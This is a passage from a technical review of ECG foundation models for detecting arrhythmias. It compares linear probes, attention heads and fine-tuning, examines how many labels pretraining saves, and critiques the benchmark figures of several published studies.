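Here z is the embedding, wₖ is a list of weights of the same length, and bₖ is an offset. The product wₖ · z multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight and adds up the results. For an embedding of two numbers, (1.2, −0.5), with weights of (2, 1) and an offset of −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9 and the probability is 0.71. A real embedding might have 768 numbers, so each label would need 768 weights and one offset. Five labels would need 3,845 parameters, while a large encoder such as ST-MEM has about 90 million.

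A linear probe has so few weights that it trains quickly and its settings hardly vary. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026) describes a typical set: 100 passes through the data in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.001. *MS-ECG-FM* describes linear probing as the leading way to compare encoders of different designs, because a single linear layer is easy to train the same way for all of them. Fine-tuning needs different settings for each network, and finding the best ones takes a lot of computing.

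The second protocol also freezes the encoder but replaces the plain average with a small attention head. Averaging dilutes brief events. If a premature beat occupies two of 50 time steps, it contributes only 4% of the average. An attention head learns which patches to emphasise. In its simplest form, it learns one extra list of numbers, q, and combines the patch embeddings zᵢ as follows:

z = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · zⱼ)

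Patches whose embeddings resemble q get more weight. If q comes to match the embeddings of wide, early QRS complexes, a single premature beat can dominate the result.

In full fine-tuning, researchers add a head with random weights to the pretrained encoder and train both together. In the fourth protocol, they first train the head with the encoder frozen, then unfreeze the encoder and continue training both.

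Some papers use these names loosely. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of frozen encoders, applies the term linear probing to five classifiers, including decision trees and a small neural network. Only logistic regression is linear. The other four can find patterns that a linear classifier misses, so their scores are not comparable with those of a true linear probe.

### What the scores mean

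A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers can separate ECGs with a given label from those without it. An embedding can contain the necessary information and still fail this test. Suppose one of its numbers is the difference between two successive RR intervals, in milliseconds. In a regular rhythm this number is near 0, while in atrial fibrillation it might be +200 in one ECG and −200 in another. A weighted sum only rises or only falls as this number grows, so no threshold can put both fibrillation ECGs on one side and the regular ECG on the other. If the embedding held the size of the difference without its sign, a threshold of 100 would separate them.

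An encoder with a low probe score may still be useful. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) tested several encoders on detecting atrial fibrillation in optical pulse recordings from wrist-worn sensors, a type of signal absent from the pretraining data. ECG-JEPA had an AUROC of 0.477 with a linear probe, no better than guessing, and 0.818 after fine-tuning. The scores alone do not show whether fine-tuning brought out information that the encoder already captured but the probe could not use, or built new features from the labelled recordings.

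A high probe score is easier to interpret because a probe's few thousand weights can do little processing of their own. The encoder's output must already make the arrhythmias easy to distinguish. Measuring how much of this comes from pretraining requires a comparison with an untrained encoder.

Fine-tuning tests the encoder as a starting point. Training changes the original embeddings, so the score reflects the pretrained weights, the labels and the training settings together. With few labels, one risk is overfitting, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a few dozen ECGs. In *Beyond full fine-tuning*, Monachino, Zanchi and colleagues adapted an encoder to detect atrial fibrillation using 1% of the CinC 2017 training data, or roughly 70 recordings. After full fine-tuning, the AUROC was 1.000 on the training recordings and 0.893 on the test recordings. A linear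 probe fitted the training recordings less closely (0.975) but did better on the test recordings (0.923).

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already useful. With the standard loss, the signal that tells the encoder how to change a given embedding is:

∂loss/∂z = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)wₖ

Here yₖ is 1 if the ECG has label k and 0 otherwise. At the start of fine-tuning, the head's weights wₖ are random, so this sum points in a random direction. The first updates therefore move the encoder's features in directions unrelated to any diagnosis. Later training can correct this when there are many labels, but a few dozen labeled ECGs may not be enough.

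### How the protocol changes the rankings

Al-Masud and colleagues tested eight released models under the linear, attention-head and full fine-tuning protocols, and trained two networks from scratch for comparison. Their benchmark has 26 tasks on 12 public datasets, with 1,650 separate outputs. The tasks range from reading ECGs, which is the most relevant to arrhythmias, to estimating age and predicting death.

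The ten models were ranked by redrawing the test set at random 1,000 times, and models whose scores did not differ significantly were given the same rank. The table shows each pretrained model's median rank on tasks that involve reading adult ECGs and its AUROC on PTB-XL's 12 rhythm labels.

| Model | Rank, fine-tuned | Rank, attention head | Rank, linear | Rhythm AUROC, fine-tuned | Rhythm AUROC, attention head | Rhythm AUROC, linear |
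|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| ECG-JEPA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| ECG-CPC | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.938 |
| ECG-FM | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.959 | 0.931 | 0.865 |
| MERL | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| ST-MEM | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.902 |
| KED | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.888 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

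ECG-CPC falls from first to seventh when a linear head replaces fine-tuning. It is pretrained to predict the next moments of a recording, which does not require a single embedding for the whole ECG. Al-Masud and colleagues suggest this is probably why averaging its output works poorly. This cannot be the only cause of such losses, because MERL is pretrained to match whole recordings with reports, and its rhythm AUROC also drops from 0.928 with an attention head to 0.877 with a linear one.

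ECG-FM needs fine-tuning to rank high. MERL's median rank is nearly the same with fine-tuning as with a linear head, but its scores differ. On CODE-15, whose six labels all concern rhythm or conduction, MERL's AUROC is 0.982 after fine-tuning and 0.716 with a linear head.

ST-MEM ranks higher in the linear test than after fine-tuning because other models' scores drop. Its own AUROCs in the two tests differ by at most 0.002 on 14 of the 15 sets of adult labels. This similarity suggests that the benchmark's fine-tuning settings gave ST-MEM little benefit, and later work with other settings supports this.

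The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had the largest effect of any setting. Al-Masud and colleagues used 0.001 for the head and divided it by 10 for one part of the encoder and by 100 for the other. When they used the same rate throughout, AUROC on all 71 PTB-XL labels fell from 0.915 to 0.499 for HuBERT-ECG and from 0.927 to 0.504 for ECG-FM, which is no better than chance. ECG-JEPA's fell from 0.940 to 0.779.

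All three are transformers, networks that relate every patch of the signal to every other. A likely explanation is that the training algorithm, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, even when the error is small. Weights in large transformers are typically a few hundredths, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a few dozen steps in one direction can erase a pretrained value.

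The reduced rates did not help every model. With a single rate, ECGFounder scored about the same and KED scored higher, at 0.918 instead of 0.889. The higher score would have placed KED above ST-MEM and HuBERT-ECG on that task, so it came last partly because of the reduced rates.

Input length also affects results. Where a model allowed it, Al-Masud and colleagues averaged its predictions for four 2.5-second pieces, which worked better than a single ten-second input. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* reports that shortening the input to 2.5 seconds can substantially harm the embeddings of existing models. The two findings are compatible, since the four pieces together still cover the whole recording. But at 70 beats per minute, a 2.5-second piece contains about three beats and only two RR intervals. The model cannot compare intervals from different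 pieces, because the predictions are averaged only after each piece is processed, and this could matter for an irregular rhythm.

### Repeating the comparison with different seeds

Redrawing the test set shows how much a score depends on the choice of test patients, but not how much it depends on chance during training. For their BenchECG benchmark, Lunelli and colleagues trained every model five times with different random seeds, which changed the head's starting weights and the order of the training ECGs. They compared ST-MEM, ECG-JEPA, ECGFounder and their own new model, xECG, on ten tasks.

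The pretrained models performed more similarly after fine-tuning than with linear probes. On five broad diagnostic groups in PTB-XL, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.008 after fine-tuning and 0.050 with linear probes. On CPSC2018, whose labels include atrial fibrillation and premature beats, the gap was 0.023 after fine-tuning and 0.046 with probes. Lunelli and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can hide differences between encoders by overwriting their features. This is a good reason to use probes when studying pretraining, but the gap after fine-tuning is more relevant to a hospital that plans to fine-tune.

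The two protocols' results differed more on single heartbeats. Lunelli and colleagues measured performance on MIT-BIH with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. ST-MEM scored 0.436 with a linear probe and 0.644 with fine-tuning, while xECG scored 0.674 and 0.677. The gap between the models was therefore 0.238 with the probe but only 0.033 with fine-tuning. Part of xECG's advantage may come from its ability to process long recordings, since the other models took ten seconds at a time.

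On the optical pulse recordings, ST-MEM came second with a linear probe and last after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.643. The standard deviation across its five runs was 0.049, so a single run could have given a quite different result.

AUROC can also understate what fine-tuning adds for rare rhythms. In *HEART* (2026), a new encoder had similar AUROCs with a linear probe and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised its AUPRC on PTB-XL's rhythm labels from 0.554 to 0.602. For less familiar conditions, fine-tuning may improve both measures. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026) compared four pretrained models on two inherited disorders that can cause dangerous arrhythmias. Their mean AUROC was 0.825 with linear probes and 0.904 after fine-tuning, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.045 to 0.021.

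### Training the head first

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models*, tested whether a better starting point for the head would improve fine-tuning. They trained a linear head on the frozen ST-MEM encoder for 100 passes through the data, then unfroze the encoder and trained all the weights.

In the second stage they also used stochastic depth, which makes a network less dependent on any one of its parts. Each block in ST-MEM adds a correction f(x) to its input x. During training, stochastic depth skips the correction with a probability of 10%, so the output is x instead of x + f(x).

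Replacing ST-MEM's original fine-tuning recipe with the new one raised the AUROC on all 71 PTB-XL labels from 0.898 to 0.945 and the AUPRC from 0.307 to 0.414. The new recipe trained on 30% of the data still beat the original trained on all of it. On the 12 rhythm labels, the AUROC was already high and rose only from 0.968 to 0.975, while the AUPRC rose from 0.559 to 0.689. The uncertainty in the rhythm AUPRCs is large, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.520 to 0.656 for the original recipe and 0.623 to 0.774 for the new one. Some rhythms are so rare that the test set contains only one or two examples of them.

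Most of the benefit came from training the head first. Removing that stage lowered the AUROC on the tuning data by 3.9% and the AUPRC by 25.9%, while removing stochastic depth lowered them by 0.8% and 3.5%. The larger drop fits the idea that a randomly initialized head damages pretrained features. A result from Al-Masud and colleagues fits it too. Their linear probe of ST-MEM reached 0.908 on the same labels, slightly more than the original recipe achieved by adjusting every weight.

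Al-Masud and colleagues also got 0.908 from ST-MEM with fine-tuning. The improvement to 0.945 is larger than the gap between ECG-CPC and HuBERT-ECG in their benchmark, so a better recipe can matter more than a different encoder. But Zhou and colleagues tested only ST-MEM, so other encoders may gain less.

### Changing fewer weights

Monachino and colleagues looked for a compromise between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. They pretrained one encoder on about 855,000 five-second segments and adapted it in several ways. Partial fine-tuning changes only some of the encoder's blocks, between one and six in their experiments. BitFit changes only the encoder's offsets, which are equivalent to bₖ in the linear classifier's formula. Both methods also train the head.

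They tested each adapted model on held-out recordings from the training dataset and on a second dataset that supplied no training data. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on the held-out recordings first, then the AUROC on the second dataset. The second dataset is a collection from Georgia in the United States, except for ventricular rhythms, which were tested on 35 recordings from Creighton University.

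| Task and training data | Full fine-tuning | Partial fine-tuning | BitFit | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, all of CinC 2017 | 0.953 / 0.863 | 0.963 / 0.906 | 0.964 / 0.927 | 0.964 / 0.932 |
| Atrial fibrillation, 1% of CinC 2017 | 0.893 / 0.881 | 0.913 / 0.895 | 0.920 / 0.900 | 0.923 / 0.898 |
| Atrial fibrillation, 1% of PTB-XL | 0.974 / 0.912 | 0.975 / 0.915 | 0.960 / 0.909 | 0.955 / 0.902 |
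| Dangerous ventricular rhythms, 22 recordings | 0.991 / 0.981 | 0.995 / 0.974 | 0.987 / 0.982 | 0.955 / 0.955 |
| 22 diagnoses, all of PTB-XL | 0.888 / 0.778 | 0.891 / 0.791 | 0.828 / 0.767 | 0.803 / 0.744 |

For atrial fibrillation, a linear probe usually matched or beat full fine-tuning, especially on the second dataset, probably because the frozen embeddings already separated fibrillation from other rhythms. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* found a similar pattern with ECGFounder on CODE-15, where the best classifier on its frozen embeddings had an F1 of 0.97 for atrial fibrillation with fewer than 500 ECGs and 0.96 with more than 5,000. However, ECGFounder had already been trained on recorded diagnoses of the rhythm, while Monachino and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on other datasets.

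The results for 1% of PTB-XL are an exception, since full fine-tuning beat the probe on both datasets. Having few labels is therefore not enough reason to freeze the encoder.

Detecting ventricular rhythms and the 22 diagnoses required changes to the encoder. On the diagnoses, full fine-tuning scored 0.085 higher in test AUROC than the linear probe, although it overfitted more. The gap between training and test AUROC was 0.105 for fine-tuning and 0.021 for the probe. This gap shows how much a model has memorised, and a model can memorise a lot while also learning more that is useful.

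Partial fine-tuning was always close to the best result in the table, but the number of blocks that Monachino and colleagues fine-tuned varied with the task. Choosing this number requires setting aside labelled ECGs for tuning, which a hospital with only 50 labels may not be able to do.

### Continuing pretraining on local ECGs

A hospital can also continue an encoder's pretraining on its own unlabelled ECGs before adapting it. Do, Do and colleagues (2026) tried this with ECG-FM in *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models...*. Their results concern structural heart disease, such as faulty valves and weak pumping, not arrhythmias.

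Researchers used EchoNext, a public dataset of 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University Irving Medical Center with labels based on heart ultrasound. They first ran ECG-FM's pretraining task on the training ECGs without using their labels, then fine-tuned the top five of the model's 12 transformer blocks on six labels. The extra pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.839 to 0.850 and the AUPRC from 0.405 to 0.417.

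This gain is modest. Do and colleagues had more than 70,000 labelled ECGs for fine-tuning and used the same recordings for the extra pretraining. A hospital with 100 labelled ECGs and 100,000 unlabelled ones might benefit more, but they did not test that case.

They also varied how much of the encoder they changed after the extra pretraining:

| Parts trained with labels | Trainable weights | AUROC | AUPRC |
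|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.60 million | 0.823 | 0.367 |
| Head and top block | 13.11 million | 0.840 | 0.398 |
| Head and top 5 blocks | 41.46 million | 0.850 | 0.417 |
| Head and top 9 blocks | 69.81 million | 0.851 | 0.426 |
| Head and all 12 blocks | 91.08 million | 0.850 | 0.430 |
| Entire model | 91.48 million | 0.848 | 0.420 |

The AUROC stopped improving after about five blocks. The head is a small two-layer network, so even the first row is not a linear probe. Do and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the encoder and adds small trainable matrices to it. With 1.19 million trainable weights, LoRA had an AUROC of 0.820, slightly below that of the head alone.

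The study is also another example of how settings affect rankings. Even without the extra pretraining, ECG-FM beat ECGFounder and HuBERT-ECG on EchoNext. In the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues, fine-tuned ECG-FM came last of the eight pretrained models on the same dataset, with an AUROC of 0.772. The two studies used different label sets and froze different parts of the models, so their scores are not directly comparable, but neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing an encoder.

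### Choosing a protocol

A linear probe is a good first comparison of encoders because it takes little compute and is hard to get wrong. Adding an attention head helps avoid rejecting a model like ECG-CPC just because it works poorly with averaging. Frozen encoders are also practical for a hospital that wants many detectors. The hospital can store 768 numbers for each ECG and train 769 weights to add a detector for a new rhythm, without affecting its existing detectors.

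Fine-tuning is the relevant test when the aim is the best possible detector for one task, with the head trained first and the learning rate tuned separately for each encoder. The time and memory it needs differ widely between models. Lunelli and colleagues fine-tuned ST-MEM on PTB-XL in 67 minutes with 28.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, while xECG needed 7 minutes and 4.2 gigabytes for the same number of training steps.

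With few labels, the choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning also depends on the target rhythm. For atrial fibrillation, a linear probe is a strong first attempt and may transfer better to other devices. For ventricular tachycardia, the results favour fine-tuning at least part of the encoder. To find out whether continued pretraining on its own unlabelled ECGs helps, a hospital would have to fine-tune the same encoder with and without that step and compare the two versions on arrhythmia labels.

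## How many labels pretraining saves

Researchers usually measure how many labels pretraining saves by adapting the same pretrained model with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labelled training ECGs and scoring each version on the same test set. A hospital planning a detector needs to know the number of ECGs its cardiologists would have to label, not just the percentage, and how many of those ECGs would show the arrhythmia.

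### What 1% of PTB-XL contains

Wang and colleagues, who built MELP, had 16,832 training recordings for PTB-XL's 12 rhythm labels, so a 1% sample was 168 recordings. About 7% of recordings show atrial fibrillation, or about 12 in the sample. Atrial flutter appears in about 0.35%, or 0.6 recordings per sample on average, and a random 1% sample has a 56% chance of containing none. Third-degree heart block, which is grouped with conduction faults in PTB-XL, is rarer still, with about 13 examples in the whole training set. A random 1% sample has a nearly 90% chance of containing none of them.

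Macro-AUROC gives every rhythm equal weight, so flutter counts as much as fibrillation even if the training set has no examples of it. When a label has no positives, training only lowers its predicted probability for every ECG, which leaves the test ECGs ranked in a nearly arbitrary order. This may partly explain why, with 1% of the labels, five of the 15 pretrained models that Wang and colleagues compared scored below 0.5 on rhythm, including CLOCS at 0.472.

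MELP did far better. The table compares its linear-probe AUROC with those of ECG-FM, which usually came second with 1% of the labels, and MERL, which also learned from reports. The "no labels" column gives MELP's and MERL's scores from comparing each ECG with a written description of each condition.

| Test labels | Recordings at 1% | Model | No labels | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
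| PTB-XL rhythm | 168 | MELP | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| | | ECG-FM | – | 0.815 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| | | MERL | 0.785 | 0.533 | 0.829 | 0.883 |
| CPSC2018 | 50 | MELP | 0.842 | 0.885 | 0.918 | 0.943 |
| | | ECG-FM | – | 0.822 | 0.895 | 0.933 |
| | | MERL | 0.828 | 0.703 | 0.853 | 0.906 |
| CSN | 165 | MELP | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.848 | 0.902 |
| | | ECG-FM | – | 0.715 | 0.832 | 0.889 |
| | | MERL | 0.744 | 0.666 | 0.827 | 0.880 |

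MELP's lead over ECG-FM on the rhythm labels was 0.074 with 1% of the training labels and 0.042 with all of them. On CPSC2018, the lead shrank from 0.064 to 0.011. Matching ECGs and reports at three scales also helped most when labels were few. A version of MELP that matched only whole recordings with whole reports scored 0.838 on the rhythm labels with 1% of the training labels, so the two finer scales added 0.050, compared with 0.019 when all the labels were used.

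MELP achieved most of its 1%-label performance without any labels. Training on 168 labelled recordings raised its rhythm AUROC by 0.034, and training on 165 from CSN raised its CSN score by 0.006. MERL did worse with 1% of the labels than with none on all three datasets. A linear probe starts from random weights and doesn't use what the model learned about words, and a few dozen positive examples may be too few to make up for that. A hospital with a report-supervised model and very few labels should therefore try classifying ECGs using written descriptions before it trains anything.

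MELP's lead over ST-MEM in this comparison means little, because ST-MEM was probably badly tuned. Wang and colleagues report 0.704 for ST-MEM on CPSC2018 with 100% of the training data, while Al-Masud and colleagues got 0.945 from a linear probe of the same model on the same dataset. A different split of the recordings is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.24. Wang and colleagues also give only one score per setting, although a different draw of 168 recordings could add or remove the only case of flutter. Their comparison includes no network trained from scratch and no random encoder (a baseline that a later section covers), so it shows how well MELP performs with few labels but not how many labels pretraining saved.

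### The labels that the percentage leaves out

Wang and colleagues reduced the training set but kept the full validation set, the labelled ECGs reserved for tuning. They trained each probe for up to 50 passes through the data and stopped early based on its AUROC on the validation set. For the rhythm labels, that set has 2,100 recordings, more than 12 times as many as the 1% training set. Counting both sets, the "1%" run used 2,268 labelled recordings and the "100%" run used 18,932, a reduction of 88% rather than 99%.

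A hospital with only 168 labelled ECGs would have to draw its validation set from them. Setting aside a fifth would leave 134 recordings for training and 34 for validation, and those 34 would include two or three cases of atrial fibrillation. With two cases, moving one from the top of the model's ranking to the middle lowers the AUROC by 0.25, so the hospital could hardly tell whether one version of the model was better than another or had scored higher by chance.

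Published 1% scores therefore include help that such a hospital would not have. Every model in a comparison gets the same help, so their ranking may still hold. But the scores are probably too high, especially for fine-tuned networks, which depend more on stopping training at the right moment. These counts also exclude the labels needed to check the finished detector. A later section calculates how many are needed.

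### The scaling curve and the label efficiency ratio

Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC on EchoNext, repeatedly halving both the training and validation sets until 1/128 of the data remained. Each subset kept roughly the same mix of diagnoses, ages and sexes. They used only labels with more than 10,000 cases, so that no label ran out of positives. They also trained a network from scratch, using the same type of layers (S4) as ECG-CPC.

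They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

error = C·N^(−α) + L₀

The error is 1 minus the macro-AUROC, and N is the number of labelled training ECGs. C sets the height of the curve, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error falls as N grows. For S4, α is 0.206, so doubling the labels removes 13% of the error above L₀. For ECG-JEPA, α is 0.083, so doubling them removes 6%. ECG-JEPA starts with a lower error and improves less with each new label.

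The label efficiency ratio compares two curves at the same error:

r = N*/N

N is the number of labels S4 needs, and N* is the number the pretrained model needs to match it. A ratio N*/N of 0.25 means the pretrained model needs a quarter as many labels.

For N = 1,000, the calculation for ECG-JEPA runs as follows:

1. S4 has C = 0.677, α = 0.206 and L₀ = 0.089. Its error is 0.677 × 1,000^(−0.206) + 0.089 = 0.252, which is an AUROC of 0.748.
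2. ECG-JEPA has C = 0.402, α = 0.083 and an L₀ of practically zero. It reaches the same error when 0.402 × N*^(−0.083) = 0.252.
3. Solving for N* gives about 276 ECGs, so r is about 0.28. The published value is 0.27, and the difference comes from rounding.

The table gives the published ratios, with the corresponding number of labels for each pretrained model in brackets.

| Labels for S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC |
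|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.30 (75) | 0.11 (28) | 0.21 (53) |
| 500 | 0.40 (200) | 0.17 (85) | 0.27 (135) |
| 1,000 | 0.51 (510) | 0.27 (270) | 0.34 (340) |
| 2,000 | 0.62 (1,240) | 0.40 (800) | 0.40 (800) |

Al-Masud and colleagues write in their main text that between 250 and 1,000 labels, the ratio goes from 0.30 to 0.62 for ECGFounder, from 0.11 to 0.42 for ECG-JEPA and from 0.21 to 0.40 for ECG-CPC. But in their table and fitted curves, the higher value for each model occurs at 2,000 labels.

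The paper's headline claim is that pretraining improves label efficiency by 3.3 to 9 times. Those figures are the inverses of the best ratios for ECGFounder (0.30) and ECG-JEPA (0.11), both with 250 labels. Every model performs poorly with that few labels, and S4's AUROC is only about 0.69. Another of ECGFounder's ratios, 0.62, is a saving of only 1.6 times.

Another problem with the row for 250 labels is that its numbers are extrapolated. EchoNext has more than 70,000 training ECGs, so the smallest training subset in the experiment held about 550. The claim that ECG-JEPA needs 28 ECGs to match S4 with 250 therefore rests on extending both curves well below the tested range. The row for 2,000 labels is the only one whose numbers all lie within that range, and its savings are 1.6 to 2.5 times.

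The savings continue to shrink as the number of labels grows. At 10,000 labels, the fitted curves give ratios of about 0.84 for ECGFounder, 0.81 for ECG-JEPA and 0.51 for ECG-CPC. Al-Masud and colleagues recommend ECG-JEPA below about 1,000 labels and ECG-CPC above that, because ECG-CPC keeps improving up to a larger number of labels.

The estimated saving also depends on the baseline, and S4 is a strong one. If the baseline were ECGFounder's own network trained from scratch, ECGFounder's ratio at 250 labels would be near 0.20, judging from the curves, and the estimated saving would be about 5 times instead of 3.3.

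### No such curve for arrhythmias

EchoNext's labels describe structural heart disease, so the experiment did not test arrhythmias and its ratios may not apply to them. Structural disease causes subtle ECG changes that a network needs many examples to learn. Atrial fibrillation produces a clearer pattern, so a pretrained network might learn it from a handful of labels, but a network trained from scratch might also learn it quickly. Since the ratio depends on how many labels each network needs, it could be higher or lower for atrial fibrillation than for structural disease.

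Neither Al-Masud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues drew an equivalent pair of curves for rhythm labels. Fitting the formula to MELP's three scores on PTB-XL gives a rough version of one curve, with α = 0.41 and L₀ = 0.017. It falls much more steeply than the curve of any pretrained model on EchoNext. But the formula has three parameters, so it fits three points exactly and no scores are left to test the fit. The curve for training from scratch is also missing.

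One point on that missing curve is known. With all of PTB-XL's training labels, S4 trained from scratch had a rhythm AUROC of 0.956, the same as fine-tuned ECG-JEPA, so at that size ECG-JEPA's pretraining saves no labels on rhythm. A hospital would want to know how much it saves at 100 or 1,000 labels, and repeating the EchoNext experiment on a rhythm dataset would be enough to find out.

### The 91% saving of ECG-CLIP

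ECG-CLIP, a report-supervised model from Scripps Research in California, achieved a larger saving, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in September 2026. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026), researchers pretrained it on more than 1.7 million ECGs from over 540,000 people, paired with clinicians' notes. They tested it on heart attack, cardiac amyloidosis (protein deposits in the heart muscle) and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (abnormally thick heart muscle). On average across the three, it matched the next-best model trained on the full dataset while using about 91% fewer labels.

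None of the three is an arrhythmia. The study included atrial fibrillation, but the task was to predict future episodes from ECGs showing normal rhythm, and the 91% figure does not cover that task.

A saving of 91% corresponds to a ratio of 0.09, but the comparison differs from the one on EchoNext. The reference was whichever model came next best, and the candidates included three other ECG foundation models. This kind of comparison can turn a small lead into a huge saving because scaling curves are nearly flat at the right-hand end, where a few thousandths of AUROC can correspond to thousands of labels. On PTB-XL's rhythm labels, MELP scored 0.888 with 168 training recordings and MERL scored 0.883 with 16,832. By this measure, MELP saved 99% of the labels, but both models had been pretrained, so the result does not measure the benefit of pretraining itself.

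ECG-CLIP's advantage over the other ECG foundation models was clearest with as few as 10 positive examples and generally disappeared as the number of labels increased. Giorgio Quer, the senior author, said that the model needs about a dozen confirmed ECGs of a disease. Finding a dozen can still mean reading about 6,000 unselected ECGs if the rhythm is present in one in 500. Other tests can help find patients with amyloidosis or thickened heart muscle, but arrhythmias are usually diagnosed from the ECG itself, so the hospital depends on its existing reports to narrow the search.

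### Fourteen labels per rhythm

One study, *Stabilizing Extreme Few‐Shot ECG Classification via Self‐Supervised Contrastive Pretraining* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), did compare pretraining with training from scratch on very few rhythm labels. It trained a small network on 70 labelled ECGs from PTB-XL, 14 for each of five rhythms: normal sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, and sinus rhythm that was too fast, too slow or irregular.

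The researchers pretrained the network on 16,304 PTB-XL recordings without labels, using a contrastive loss with two altered copies of each ECG as the positive pair. They then fine-tuned all the weights at a low learning rate. They used a validation set to decide when to stop training, and its labels are not included in the 70. The test set had 2,035 recordings, with the rhythms in their natural proportions.

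Zeng and colleagues ran each version with three random seeds and counted a run as collapsed if its validation score never improved after the first pass through the data. In the table, augmentation means randomly altering the labelled ECGs during training, and macro-F1 is the average F1 over the five rhythms.

| Training | Labels | Collapsed runs | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 70 | 2 of 3 | 0.115 ± 0.072 | 0.294 ± 0.252 |
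| From scratch, augmentation | 70 | 2 of 3 | 0.108 ± 0.042 | 0.206 ± 0.128 |
| Pretrained, augmentation | 70 | 1 of 3 | 0.162 ± 0.049 | 0.281 ± 0.075 |
| Pretrained | 70 | 0 of 3 | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.331 ± 0.044 |
| From scratch, balanced classes | 300 | 0 of 3 | 0.297 ± 0.018 | 0.785 ± 0.025 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of pretraining is reliable training. The narrow spread of the pretrained scores supports this, but three runs are too few to establish a collapse rate. If pretraining made no difference and two of the six runs without augmentation collapsed, both would be from-scratch runs one time in five.

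The pretrained network's accuracy is too low for any clinical use. A program that labeled every ECG "normal sinus rhythm" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.18, barely below the network's 0.192. Its F1 would be zero for the other four rhythms and so about 0.90 for normal sinus rhythm, which implies that roughly 82% of the test recordings show that rhythm. The program would therefore be right about 82% of the time, compared with 33% for the pretrained network. Part of the shortfall comes from training on equal numbers of each rhythm, which makes a network predict arrhythmias too often. An AUROC would have shown whether the network also failed to tell the rhythms apart, but Zeng and colleagues did not report one.

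They also calculate that the pretrained network reached 65% of the 300-label network's macro-F1 with 23% as many labels. The program that always predicts "sinus rhythm" reaches 61% with no labels.

The pretraining task may have limited the network's performance. Its alterations included cropping and resampling, which can make an encoder less sensitive to heart rate, and heart rate distinguishes fast and slow sinus rhythm from normal sinus rhythm. Pretraining that preserves timing might work better with the same 70 labels.

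In *Beyond Training Stability*, a letter to the journal, Korucu and Görenek (2026) welcomed the study but raised four objections. Zeng and colleagues had used only PTB-XL, and models often do worse on patients and equipment from elsewhere. Five rhythms are a small part of what a doctor looks for on an ECG. Clinicians may not trust a model whose decisions nobody can explain. And the benefit was mainly in reproducibility, with no evidence yet of better diagnosis or patient outcomes.

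Zeng and colleagues had already conceded the letter's first two points in their paper. They had also acknowledged a problem the letter omits, that their split did not account for patients whose ECGs might fall on both sides. To explain the networks' predictions, they had shown a heat map of one ECG with atrial fibrillation. The from-scratch network gave the QRS peak a weight of 0.64, while the pretrained one gave it 0.40 and spread more weight over the line between beats, where P waves would be. They interpreted this as a return to clinical reasoning. One recording is weak evidence, and attention to QRS peaks is not a mistake in itself, because their irregular spacing is a main sign of atrial fibrillation.

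The most serious objection is about reproducibility, and the comparison with a classifier that always gives the same answer strengthens it. Zeng and colleagues propose their method for rare conditions such as inherited channelopathies, which are faults in the heart's ion channels that can cause dangerous arrhythmias. They tested it on common rhythms to compare it with a network trained on 300 labels, and even for these, 14 examples per rhythm were not enough for a usable classifier.

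## Comparing pretrained models with untrained encoders and supervised networks

Measuring how much pretraining contributed requires comparing the pretrained encoder's probe score with that of the same network with random weights. If the pretrained encoder reaches an AUROC of 0.81 on rhythm labels, pretraining added almost nothing if the random encoder reaches 0.79, but nearly everything if it reaches 0.50. Only 11 of the 28 papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed included a random encoder. A network trained from scratch on the same labelled ECGs is another useful baseline, because a hospital with enough labels could use one and skip pretraining.

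### Why an untrained encoder works at all

Random filters still respond to the signal, and a classifier can use those responses. In a network simplified to one layer, each number in the embedding is:

zₖ = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, wₖ · xₜ)

Here xₜ is a short stretch of signal starting at time step t, wₖ is a filter with random weights, and T is the number of time steps. The max function replaces negative responses with zero.

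A random filter might cover two samples and have the weights (−0.7, 0.9). On a flat line at zero, it outputs 0. If a QRS complex is a single sample of height 1, the filter outputs 0.9 as the signal rises and −0.7, which is set to 0, as it falls, so each beat adds 0.9 to the sum of the outputs. Over a ten-second ECG, this sum is 9 for ten beats and 16.2 for 18, so a threshold on it separates a normal heart rate from a fast one. The sum also depends on QRS width, because a complex two samples wide adds 1.1 instead of 0.9. Other random filters mix rate and width in different proportions, which lets a linear classifier separate the two.

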